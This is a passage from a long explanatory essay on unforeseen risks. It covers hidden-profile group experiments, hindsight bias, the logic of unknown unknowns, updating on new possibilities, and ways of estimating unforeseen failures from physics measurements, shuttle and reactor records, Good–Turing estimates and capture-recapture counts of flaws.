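and a fact known to one person comes up with a probability of 0.3. In the groups whose information favoured B, an average discussion would therefore include 2.4 of A's eight good points and 3.0 of the four bad ones. It would include 3.0 of B's good points and 1.2 of the bad ones. B would sound like the better candidate even if everyone were trying to be fair. Stasser and Titus add that people are not entirely fair, because they tend to remember and mention facts that support the candidate they already like. After the discussion,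 members of the groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most had read those points already.

Stasser and Titus expected student groups split between B and C to exchange more information and so discover A, but the split did not help. Boyle and colleagues' investment groups judged information more fairly when their members disagreed. The student groups, however, argued mostly about B and C, and disagreement is less useful when nobody argues for the right answer.

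Later experiments have found much the same. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups with a financial incentive to find the best option still chose an inferior one most of the time. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose.

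These experiments help explain why a fact known to a few people never came up in the formal reviews for *Challenger*. They miss an important part of what went wrong on the telephone call the night before the launch, when the engineers said what they knew, repeated it with photographs and were overruled. The students in the experiments had no bosses, customer or launch date. Hidden profiles also explain little about the Millennium Bridge, since nobody on the design team seems to have had the missing fact.

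### How clear the warnings really were

Anyone who reads about these cases already knows how they ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how such knowledge affects judgement. Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were told nothing about the result. The others read that one of the four had happened, which was usually untrue.

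Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, and those who had read that Britain won gave it 57 percent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 percent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed Britain had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

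Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Students who guessed what uninformed people would have said gave estimates that were 8.7 points too high. Members of an inquiry have much the same task when they ask what a manager should have seen.

This tendency, called hindsight bias, is well supported but smaller than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a similar effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies.

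Direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), was a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians that found no significant difference and a combined effect of 0.12. Both failed studies included the same questions about depression, so they may be two reports of one project.

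The *Challenger* records show how a warning can look clearer afterwards. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. On all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, and on three of the 19 warmer flights, hot gas had burned or heated a sealing ring in the kind of joint that later failed. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven affected would be about one in 250.

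But all four cold flights had also undergone the high-pressure leak check, and among the 15 flights that had it, the same calculation gives about one in 90. The 65-degree line is also easy to draw now that everyone knows the cold mattered. Three test rockets fired on the ground at 40, 45 and 49 degrees had shown no damage, and the six flights that went ahead despite the formal restriction had all landed. The engineers were still right to object, since a forecast far outside all flight experience is a good reason to wait, but they did not have proof, and the managers were not ignoring an obvious fact.

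All four cases also ended in failure, which is why people wrote reports about them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 risky projects end in disaster, and that engineers warned against 9 of those 10 and against 300 of the 990 that went well. Inquiries would find an ignored warning in nine disasters out of ten. A manager who received a warning would face a 3 percent chance of disaster (9 in 309). That is about twenty times the risk without a warning, so the warning is worth acting on if the precaution is cheap. But a manager who cancelled every project that drew a warning would cancel about 33 sound ones for each disaster avoided. The evidence for the normalisation of deviance has the same problem, because sociologists seldom study an organisation that comes to accept an odd reading and turns out to be right.

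For the same reason, the cases cannot show how often somebody already knows about a flaw. Investigators question people and read documents, so they are much more likely to find a memo in a filing cabinet than a paper in a foreign journal that nobody involved had heard of. People inside the organization knew about the flaw in two of these cases, a journal paper described it in another, and perhaps nobody knew about it in the fourth, but the true proportions could be very different.

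## Whether anyone can know what they have not thought of

Logicians have a short proof that nobody can list their own unknown unknowns, so planners who accept that their plan probably contains some still cannot list them. The proof uses two definitions.

Let *p* be the statement that the family's floor tiles contain asbestos. A person is ignorant whether *p* if they know neither *p* nor its opposite. With K for "knows that" and ¬ for "not", this is

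I*p* = ¬K*p* and ¬K¬*p*

The philosopher Kit Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, called a person Rumsfeld ignorant of *p* if they are ignorant whether *p* and don't know that they are, which is

I*p* and ¬KI*p*

This is close to the definition of an unknown unknown, and it covers the family's false belief about its wall too.

### Why nobody can name their own unknown unknowns

Suppose the family knows that it is Rumsfeld ignorant about the asbestos. Then it knows that it is ignorant of whether the tiles contain asbestos, and it also knows that it doesn't know it is ignorant. People can only know what is true, so the family doesn't know it is ignorant, which contradicts the supposition. Nobody, therefore, can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant of a particular thing.

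Once the family realises that it doesn't know whether its tiles contain asbestos, the asbestos becomes a known unknown. The proof applies to one person at one time, so a surveyor can know today that the family is Rumsfeld ignorant about asbestos, and the family can know next week that it was.

Fine proved a similar result about second-order ignorance, which means not knowing whether one is ignorant whether *p*. This proof also assumes the KK principle, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. By that principle, someone who knew whether the tiles contained asbestos would know that they weren't ignorant about it. So anyone who doesn't know whether they are ignorant about the asbestos must be ignorant about it without knowing that they are. This makes them Rumsfeld ignorant, and nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant.

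On these assumptions, a person must be in one of three conditions. They may know whether *p*, they may be ignorant and know it, or they may be ignorant without knowing it, without knowing that they don't know it, and so on at every level. Fine called the last condition a black hole.

The result means, as Fine pointed out, that the family can't always audit its plan by writing down everything it knows and concluding that it doesn't know anything missing from the list. If the family is second-order ignorant about asbestos, no statement about asbestos is on the list, but the family can't know this.

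### Knowing without knowing that you know

The KK principle is controversial. A plumber may remember correctly where she put a valve fifteen years ago but be unsure whether she is remembering or guessing. Many people would say that she knows where the valve is without knowing that she knows. If they are right, she can also know that she is unsure whether she knows, so the result about second-order ignorance fails for her.

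The best-known argument against the KK principle is Timothy Williamson's, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). It can be adapted to someone who sees a fridge across a showroom and can't judge its height to the inch. They know that if it were 61 inches tall, they couldn't rule out 60, and likewise for every other height. They can rule out one inch, and by the KK principle they know that they can. But if the fridge were two inches tall, they couldn't rule out one inch, so they can conclude that it isn't two inches tall. The same reasoning then rules out three inches, four inches and eventually the fridge's real height. Williamson blames the KK principle for this absurd result, though some philosophers blame other steps.

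Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, defended the KK principle only for a very strong kind of knowledge, based on conclusive evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*. Planners seldom have that kind of knowledge, so they should rely more on the result about Rumsfeld ignorance, which doesn't need the principle. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025) states that the result needs only the ordinary rules of the logic and the assumption that what people know is true.

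### Knowing that there are some

The family can still know that it has unknown unknowns. If every renovation on its street ran into something nobody had expected, the family has good reason to think its own will too. It can have a belief about how many surprises there are without knowing what any of them is.

Fine also proved that, assuming the KK principle, nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one statement on a given finite list. So the family can't write down ten worries and know that one of them is an unknown unknown in this sense. It has reason to expect surprises that it can't yet write down, and it can set money aside for them but can't assign anyone to check them.

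Some logicians think Fine's results are less important than they look. In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues accept that nobody can know their own Rumsfeld ignorance, but argue that asserting it can still be justified. They call the limit an artefact of the formal system Fine used. In their logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, even if nobody ever learns of that proof. But a proof nobody has learned of won't help a family decide what to do. They also have to assume that the person making the assertion is not the person who is ignorant, since someone who could prove both *p* and that they didn't know *p* would be in what they call a puzzling situation. But there was already no problem when two people are involved, since a surveyor can know about a family's ignorance. One of their examples is whether anything exists beyond the observable universe,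 but that is a known unknown for anyone who asks the question.

Jie Fan raised a more technical objection by showing that in Fine's setting, Rumsfeld ignorance can be defined in terms of ordinary ignorance, which makes some of the theorems trivial. To avoid this, Fan used a stricter standard for knowing that one is ignorant than for knowing whether *p*. Under this standard, people still cannot know their own Rumsfeld ignorance or second-order ignorance, but they can be Rumsfeld ignorant without being second-order ignorant.

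Fan also questioned the black hole, in which every higher order of ignorance reduces to the second. Fan's 2023 preprint cites other researchers who find this reduction problematic. The published version, *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (Fan, 2026), uses weaker logics, and the reduction does not hold in any of them. So whether ignorance has three possible conditions or many depends on how much one assumes about the people who are ignorant. The result about Rumsfeld ignorance depends much less on those assumptions.

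### Never having heard of asbestos

Fine's definitions fit the family's mistake about the wall better than its ignorance of the asbestos. In the standard logic, a person knows whatever is true in every possible situation they can't rule out. So if the family is Rumsfeld ignorant about its wall, it can't rule out a situation in which it knows whether the wall carries weight. That fits a family that wrongly thinks it knows, but it is a poor description of one that has never heard of asbestos in floor tiles, because that family has no opinion about whether it knows.

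*Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2017) divides coming to know something into two tasks. A person must first be able to represent it in thought or language, and then have good enough reasons to believe it. Ordinary ignorance is a failure at the second task, where someone can ask the question but can't answer it. For some discoveries, such as that the universe is expanding, being able to ask the question was a large part of the achievement.

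Bonzio and colleagues (2023) built a logic for ignorance that comes from being unfamiliar with what a statement means. One of their examples is Max Planck, who knew that the theory of how hot bodies radiate went wrong at high frequencies. The solution was that energy comes in packets, but physics didn't yet have that idea, so nobody could have listed it as a possible answer to Planck's known unknown.

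In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that standard models of knowledge have no room for this condition, which they called unawareness. They asked only that it meet three requirements:

- Someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular thing.
- Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

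Suppose the family is unaware of asbestos. Then it is also unaware of this unawareness, so by the first requirement on the list, it doesn't know that the statement "the family doesn't know that it is unaware of asbestos" is true. But this statement is true in every possible situation, because nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every possible situation, so the family does know that the statement is true. This contradiction means that nobody in a standard model is ever unaware of anything.

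Dropping the model's assumption that people know everything that is always true doesn't help much. If they still know whatever follows from what they know, then someone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing.

### A model with room for it

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this problem in *Interactive Unawareness* (2006) by using several sets of situations, some more detailed than others. For the kitchen, a detailed set might have four situations, because the tiles either do or don't contain asbestos and the work finishes either on time or late. A simpler set has only two, on time and late.

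The real situation belongs to the detailed set, but the family thinks only in terms of the simpler one. Nothing in the simpler set is about asbestos, so the statement that the tiles contain asbestos is neither true nor false there. Neither is the statement that the family doesn't know that it is unaware of asbestos. Because this second statement is no longer true in every situation the family considers, the family doesn't automatically know it, and the contradiction disappears. A surveyor who thinks in terms of the detailed set can know that the family is unaware.

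Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, used a similar device, possible worlds that may be incomplete, to describe someone who has never thought about *p*. They think this is a good candidate for the kind of ignorance that can excuse a person morally. They also modelled what happens when someone tells that person about *p*.

In the two-set model, the family can't even suspect that something is missing. An earlier logic by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo could describe a person who knows that there are facts they are unaware of, but not one who is unsure whether there are any, as most careful planners probably are. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) changed the models so that they could describe that uncertainty too.

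### Making room for a new possibility

When the family does hear about asbestos, it has to add a new possibility to its forecast. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for changing probabilities, can't do this. It only shifts probability among possibilities that already have some, away from those the evidence counts against.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). The new possibility gets a share of the probability, and the old ones shrink in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If the new possibility gets *q*, each old probability becomes

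new probability = old probability × (1 − *q*)

Suppose the family gave three outcomes the probabilities in the table, then read about asbestos and decided there was a 20 percent chance that the work would have to stop while specialists removed the tiles.

| Outcome | Before | After reading about asbestos | After a test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done in 6 weeks | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Done in 8 weeks | 30% | 24% | 30% |
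| Done in 10 weeks | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Work stops for removal | not considered | 20% | 0% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, which undoes the change exactly if the test is reliable. This is why Karni and Vierø called their rule reverse Bayesianism. They derived it from the assumption that, roughly, learning of a new possibility doesn't change which of two bets on the old possibilities a person prefers.

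That assumption is sometimes wrong, as the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued, because a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If the family reads that asbestos is common in houses of a certain age, it may remember that its pipes are that old too. It should then raise the probability of 10 weeks relative to 6 weeks, which changes the 5 to 2 ratio between them.

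The rule also doesn't specify how large *q* should be, so a planner can follow it perfectly and still choose a value that is badly wrong. The students who judged why a car wouldn't start kept the ratios between the listed causes almost the same, but gave "all other problems" far too small a share.

### What scientists had not thought of

The family could have asked a surveyor, but in science there is sometimes nobody to ask. *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, builds an argument on this problem. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence and they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argued that, for the most fundamental theories, it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists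 came to accept.

Much of Stanford's evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. August Weismann did consider this, but he assumed that the material splits up as the body grows, so that a muscle cell keeps only the instructions for muscle. He apparently never considered that every cell might keep a full set and use only part of it, which is roughly what biologists now believe. Stanford concluded that today's scientists have probably missed serious alternatives too.

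Michael Devitt replied that science has improved its methods, so the failures of the nineteenth century are a poor guide to the present. Stanford answered that peer review and competition for grants have made scientists more conservative about unusual ideas. Anjan Chakravartty gave Stanford a different reply, that an unconceived theory is no threat if it keeps the parts that explain the present theory's success. Weismann's case partly supports him, since biologists kept the idea of inherited material and dropped the splitting. But anyone who relied on the splitting would have been wrong, and nobody in 1890 had an easy way to tell which part would survive.

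### A number for "something else"

A scientist or planner who takes Stanford seriously should leave some probability for explanations they have not thought of, but this makes it hard to update on new evidence. Suppose a builder finds a damp patch on the kitchen wall and gives a leaking pipe 50 percent, condensation 40 percent and "something else" 10 percent. The patch then grows during a dry week when nobody cooks. He thinks the chance of that is 80 percent if a pipe is leaking and 10 percent if the cause is condensation. To use Bayes' rule, he also needs the chance of it if the cause is something he has never thought of, and he has no way to work that out. If he guesses 10 percent, the probability of a leak rises to 89 percent, but if he guesses 90 percent, it rises only to 75 percent.

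In 1990, Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that people have. The leak is now ten times as likely as condensation (40 to 4), whatever the builder assumes about the catch-all. This is often enough to decide what to check next, but not whether to replace the pipe, because a leak could be ten times as likely as condensation and still be unlikely.

Abner Shimony, who gave the catch-all its name in philosophy of science, thought it shouldn't have a definite probability. The other probabilities then hold only if the answer is already on the list. A builder who says "90 percent, unless it's something I haven't thought of" is following this advice. The builder is being honest, but the family still has to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

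Another approach is to assign the catch-all a probability and let each new idea take its probability from there. If the family reserved 20 percent for "something else" and then gave asbestos 15, only 5 would remain for the next surprise. John Earman pointed out in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that this leaves less and less for later theories, until a new one can get almost no probability. The family could add to the reserve after each surprise, but Bayes' rule includes no step for doing so. They would need some other basis, such as how often surprises have happened before.

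*The No Alternatives Argument* (Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, 2015) argues that a failed search for alternatives can be evidence that few exist. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kitchen is equally likely to have many hidden problems or few. An experienced surveyor would find nothing in 20 percent of kitchens with many problems and in 90 percent of those with few. If the surveyor finds nothing, the chance that there are few problems rises from 50 to 82 percent. The family would find nothing in 85 percent of kitchens with many problems and in 95 percent of those with few, so if the family finds nothing, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

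## How to estimate the chance of something unforeseen

A family deciding how much money to set aside for "something else" can use past surprises to estimate the amount, which logic and Bayes' rule don't provide. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. In the same way, anyone with good records can count how often something unforeseen has happened to people doing similar work.

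### How often error bars miss

Physics has unusually good records for checking error estimates, because physicists publish each measurement with an error bar and others later measure the same thing more precisely. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff used later results to check the old error bars on constants such as the speed of light. Their measure, the surprise index, is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old value (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*). If the old error bars were right, the index would be 2 percent, but Henrion and Fischhoff found between about 10 and 40 percent.

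The economist Robin Hanson reports on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that in the largest set, 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed 2 percent. In seven smaller sets, the figure ran from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14. Physicists did better than people guessing the length of the Nile, but their ranges still missed the true value several times more often than they should have.

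Only some of these misses have a known cause. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Six measurements made before 1973 of an asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well with each other. Later, more accurate ones differed from them by about seven standard deviations, and nobody could find a fault in the earlier experiments that explained the difference.

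In *Not Normal* (2017), Bailey repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same thing and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 120 ± 4, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they disagree by 20/5 = 4 units. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than 2, 5 and 10 units.

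| | More than 2 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several laboratories measuring the same sample | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| If errors followed a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

Moderate disagreements were about four to eight times as common as a bell curve predicts, and large ones were tens of thousands of times as common. In nuclear physics, a disagreement of 10 units is about four times rarer than one of 5 units, while a bell curve would make it some 40 million billion times rarer. Flyvbjerg found the same kind of fat tail in the costs of large projects. Because large disagreements follow this pattern, a laboratory can estimate how often it will be badly wrong from how often it has been moderately wrong,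 without knowing what the next mistake will be.

One of Bailey's examples is LEP, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In its first five years, nobody working on it considered that local trains might affect it. Better monitoring then showed odd variations in the magnetic field, and after a long search the physicists traced them to electric current that leaked from the railway and ran through the accelerator's vacuum pipe. Although no one could have listed trains as a possible source of error, physicists could have estimated the chance of an error they hadn't thought of.

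Care helps, within limits. Bailey found that six leading national laboratories had far fewer large disagreements when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, for which they share methods and regularly compare results. The same laboratories did about as badly as everyone else when they measured things like the mercury in salmon.

Records like these can hide surprises too, because measurements can agree and all be wrong. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published years apart, which suggests that physicists share methods or expect to match recent results. He therefore treats his figures as a minimum. A report by the CCSP, the US government's climate science programme, shows that for about 25 years early in the last century, the error bars on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the figure accepted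 today. These were bars of one standard deviation, which should miss about a third of the time, so one miss would mean little. But 25 years of misses suggests that each new recommendation carried over errors from the one before.

### Widening the range

The simplest way to use a record of past errors is to widen the next error bar enough to have covered the earlier misses. On a bell curve, a range of 2 standard deviations either side covers 95 percent of disagreements between measurements. In Bailey's data, covering 95 percent takes 3.5 standard deviations in medicine, 7.2 for physical constants and 9 for laboratories measuring the same sample.

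A family can do this with a builder without knowing why his earlier estimates missed. Suppose he gave each of 20 earlier customers a price range that he was 90 percent sure of, and 8 of the final prices fell outside their ranges. The family should treat his next range as having about a 40 percent chance of missing. If ranges three times as wide would have included 18 of the 20 prices, the family should triple his next range, so "$30,000, give or take $2,000" becomes $24,000 to $36,000.

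Shlyakhter (1994) used past errors in measurements, population forecasts and energy forecasts to develop a more formal version. In Hammitt and Shlyakhter's description, the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown factor of at least one, and past errors show how much that factor varies. If the stated figures were right, 5 percent of results would fall more than two standard deviations from the estimate. Allowing for errors as large as those in physical and environmental measurements raises that share to about 25 percent, and allowing for those in population and energy forecasts raises it to nearly half.

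Planners cannot count on surprises becoming rarer as their forecasts improve. Shlyakhter and his colleagues checked nearly 400 forecasts of American energy use in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The 1987 forecasts were generally closer to the truth, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the truth fell outside them just as often. The official forecasts did not state how likely the truth was to fall inside the range, so the researchers had to assume it was 68 percent. If the forecasters meant a lower probability, they were less overconfident than they look.

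Widening works when there are many past cases and the next one resembles them. It is least reliable for extremes. In nuclear physics, 0.9 percent of pairs disagreed by more than 10 units. If disagreements keep thinning out at the rate seen between 5 and 10, about one pair in 2,800 will disagree by more than 50. If they thin out somewhat faster, with a tail exponent of 3, one in 14,000 will. As planners estimate the chance of more extreme events, up to disasters that have never happened, the answer depends more on the assumed shape of the curve and less on the record.

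### Space shuttles and reactors

Engineers who build something new have no track record to consult, so they usually list the ways it could fail and add up the probabilities. This is an inside view of risk, and it assigns no probability to failures missing from the list. According to a report on collectSPACE, a space history website, before the first space shuttle flew in 1981, NASA's managers put the chance of losing it on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. Bryan O'Connor, later NASA's director of shuttle operations, instead gave the official figure as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

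Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected the formal estimates.

| Year | How the analysts made the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | Similar, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first detailed analysis, covering only some systems and parts of the flight | 1 in 131 |
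| 1998 | Similar, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full analyses, after the second accident | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 while returning to Earth, because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. The 1983 estimate was too pessimistic for the programme as a whole, but it was far closer than the one based on judgement alone.

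NASA later used what it had learned to re-estimate the risk of the early shuttle flights. According to collectSPACE, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 94 percent. It was 22 percent at the engineers' odds and about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' odds. The loss of *Challenger* is therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate and almost none against the engineers'. Analysts built the model behind NASA's high figures after both shuttle accidents, so those figures aren't independent evidence that the accidents were likely.

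Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to separate the risks that NASA had understood from those that were "unknown and underappreciated". They put the total risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. When they gave the booster and foam failures the much lower probabilities that analysts would have assigned had the two accidents never happened, the total fell to 1 in 42. The risks NASA had understood therefore made up less than a third of the total. People at NASA knew that cold could make the O-rings fail and that foam could hit the shuttle, so neither accident came from an unknown unknown in the strict sense. They had underestimated both probabilities, which is a false belief, like the family's about its wall.

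From the history of the shuttle and several other rockets, Benjamin and colleagues derived an allowance that engineers can add to a calculated risk:

- Nothing, if the same system has flown at least 125 times and its failure rate has levelled off.
- About as much again as the calculated risk, for a new system built from familiar technology with little time pressure.
- About four times the calculated risk, for a new and complex system built under significant time pressure, when cost or schedule matters as much as safety.
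- Up to nine times the calculated risk, under extreme time pressure with technology far beyond what the builders know.

If the analysis of a complex new rocket puts the chance of failure at 1 in 500, adding four times that for unforeseen risks makes the total 5 in 500, or 1 in 100. This allowance assumes that unlisted risks grow in proportion to listed ones. The argument is that a fix for one problem often protects against others. After *Columbia*, astronauts began photographing the shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs would also show damage from space debris.

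The multipliers come from very few rockets. Four supply most of the figures, and for three of those nobody had done a risk analysis at the time, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the "known" risk from the later failure record. They also already knew each rocket's record when they described the conditions that led to it. But the general direction is well supported. Across 19 launch systems, 28 percent of launches failed among each system's first five, compared with 7 percent of all launches.

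It is harder to say how fast the allowance should shrink. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve on which the total risk halves about every 40 flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then dropped sharply after each accident. It also rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a federal directive, and more debris hit the shuttle. After a change like this, a planner can infer little about the next flight from a long run of safe ones.

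The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review panel known as the Lewis Committee wrote that it was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues add that the study had set these bands, the ranges of uncertainty around its estimates, by the same procedure that makes people overconfident in laboratory experiments.

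Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in the 15,080 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the estimate. They argue that the study covered only the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima, and left out the poor control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island and the staff's mistakes at Chernobyl.

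Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. Even if the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be about a 4 percent chance of seeing three or more by then. The result also depends on how one counts, because three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting each separately gives five meltdowns, or one in 3,000. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The record supports the Lewis Committee's conclusion that the bands were too narrow, but not any exact multiplier.

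Counting past cases is still much better than making no estimate. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that engineers typically did not calculate the chance that a new dam would fail, although about one in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled.

### Kinds of trouble that have happened once

A count of past failures gives the chance of trouble in general. A planner may also want to know the chance of trouble of a kind nobody has recorded, which is what the catch-all is for. The Good–Turing method estimates this chance. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

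Suppose a builder has written down 40 things that went wrong on past jobs and sorted them into kinds, such as late deliveries, cracked tiles and hidden leaks. Eight of the kinds have happened only once. Now pick one of the 40 incidents, take it off the list, and ask whether the other 39 include one of the same kind. For a late delivery they do. For any of the eight that happened once, they don't, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. If the order of the incidents was a matter of chance, the last one had 8 chances in 40 of being new. The builder can expect about the same of the next one:

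chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all incidents = 8/40 = 20%

If a typical kitchen has three incidents, the chance that at least one will be of a kind he has never recorded is about 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. He can tell the family there is about an even chance of a new kind of incident, though he can't say what it will be.

The builder recalculates this reserve from the list after each incident, so it shrinks only when a kind of incident repeats, whereas the catch-all that Earman criticised shrinks with each discovery. If the next incident is of a new kind, nine kinds will have happened once in 41 incidents, and the reserve rises to 22 percent. If it repeats one of the eight kinds that have happened once, seven remain and the reserve falls to 17 percent.

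The way he keeps the list can easily spoil the estimate. Counting a late sink and a late tap as separate kinds raises it, because more kinds will have happened once, while counting both as "late deliveries" lowers it. If he leaves out odd events because they were flukes, he removes the entries the estimate depends on and will end up expecting nothing new.

The estimate also assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones. A builder who has spent ten years on modern flats and then takes on a house from the 1930s will meet new kinds of trouble far more often than one time in five. Forty incidents are a small sample too. If five of the builder's other kinds of incident have happened exactly twice, the 20 percent estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The estimate gives the chance of a new kind of incident but not how serious it will be, which could range from a scratched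 sink to asbestos.

### Two reviewers and the flaws neither of them found

Reviewers can also estimate how many flaws they have missed. The method comes from biologists, who estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

Suppose that Ann and Ben check the same plan separately. Ann finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben has found 10 of Ann's 20, which suggests that he finds about half of what is there. If his 15 are half of the total, the total is 30. In general,

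total ≈ (Ann's flaws × Ben's flaws) / flaws both found = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Between them they have found 25 flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. A small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If they had shared 8 flaws, the estimated total would be 37 or 38 instead of 30, and with 12 it would be 25.

The calculation works only if Ben is no more likely to find a flaw that Ann found than one she missed. This condition fails for the plan with a hundred parts, where the planner and a reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge each found 4.6 of the 14 flaws on average. About 3.3 of these would be the same flaws, mostly in the areas they both understood, so the estimated total is (4.6 × 4.6) / 3.3, or about 6. Together they have already found nearly 6, so they will conclude that almost no flaws are left when there are still 8.

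The same formula gives the right answer with a reviewer whose gaps are unrelated to the planner's. He finds 10.4 flaws and shares 3.4 with her, and (4.6 × 10.4) / 3.4 is about 14. So the method works when the reviewers are different enough, but you can't tell from the counts whether they are. A large overlap may mean that few flaws remain unfound, or that both reviewers miss the same ones, for example because they trained at the same college.

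The estimate errs in the opposite direction when reviewers divide up the work. If Ann reads only the wiring and Ben only the plumbing, they will find no flaws in common, and the formula will give an infinite total. When the overlap is low, it helps to check first whether the reviewers looked at the same things.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

None of these methods helps much with an event so rare that nobody has seen it. Then the only estimate comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

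P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

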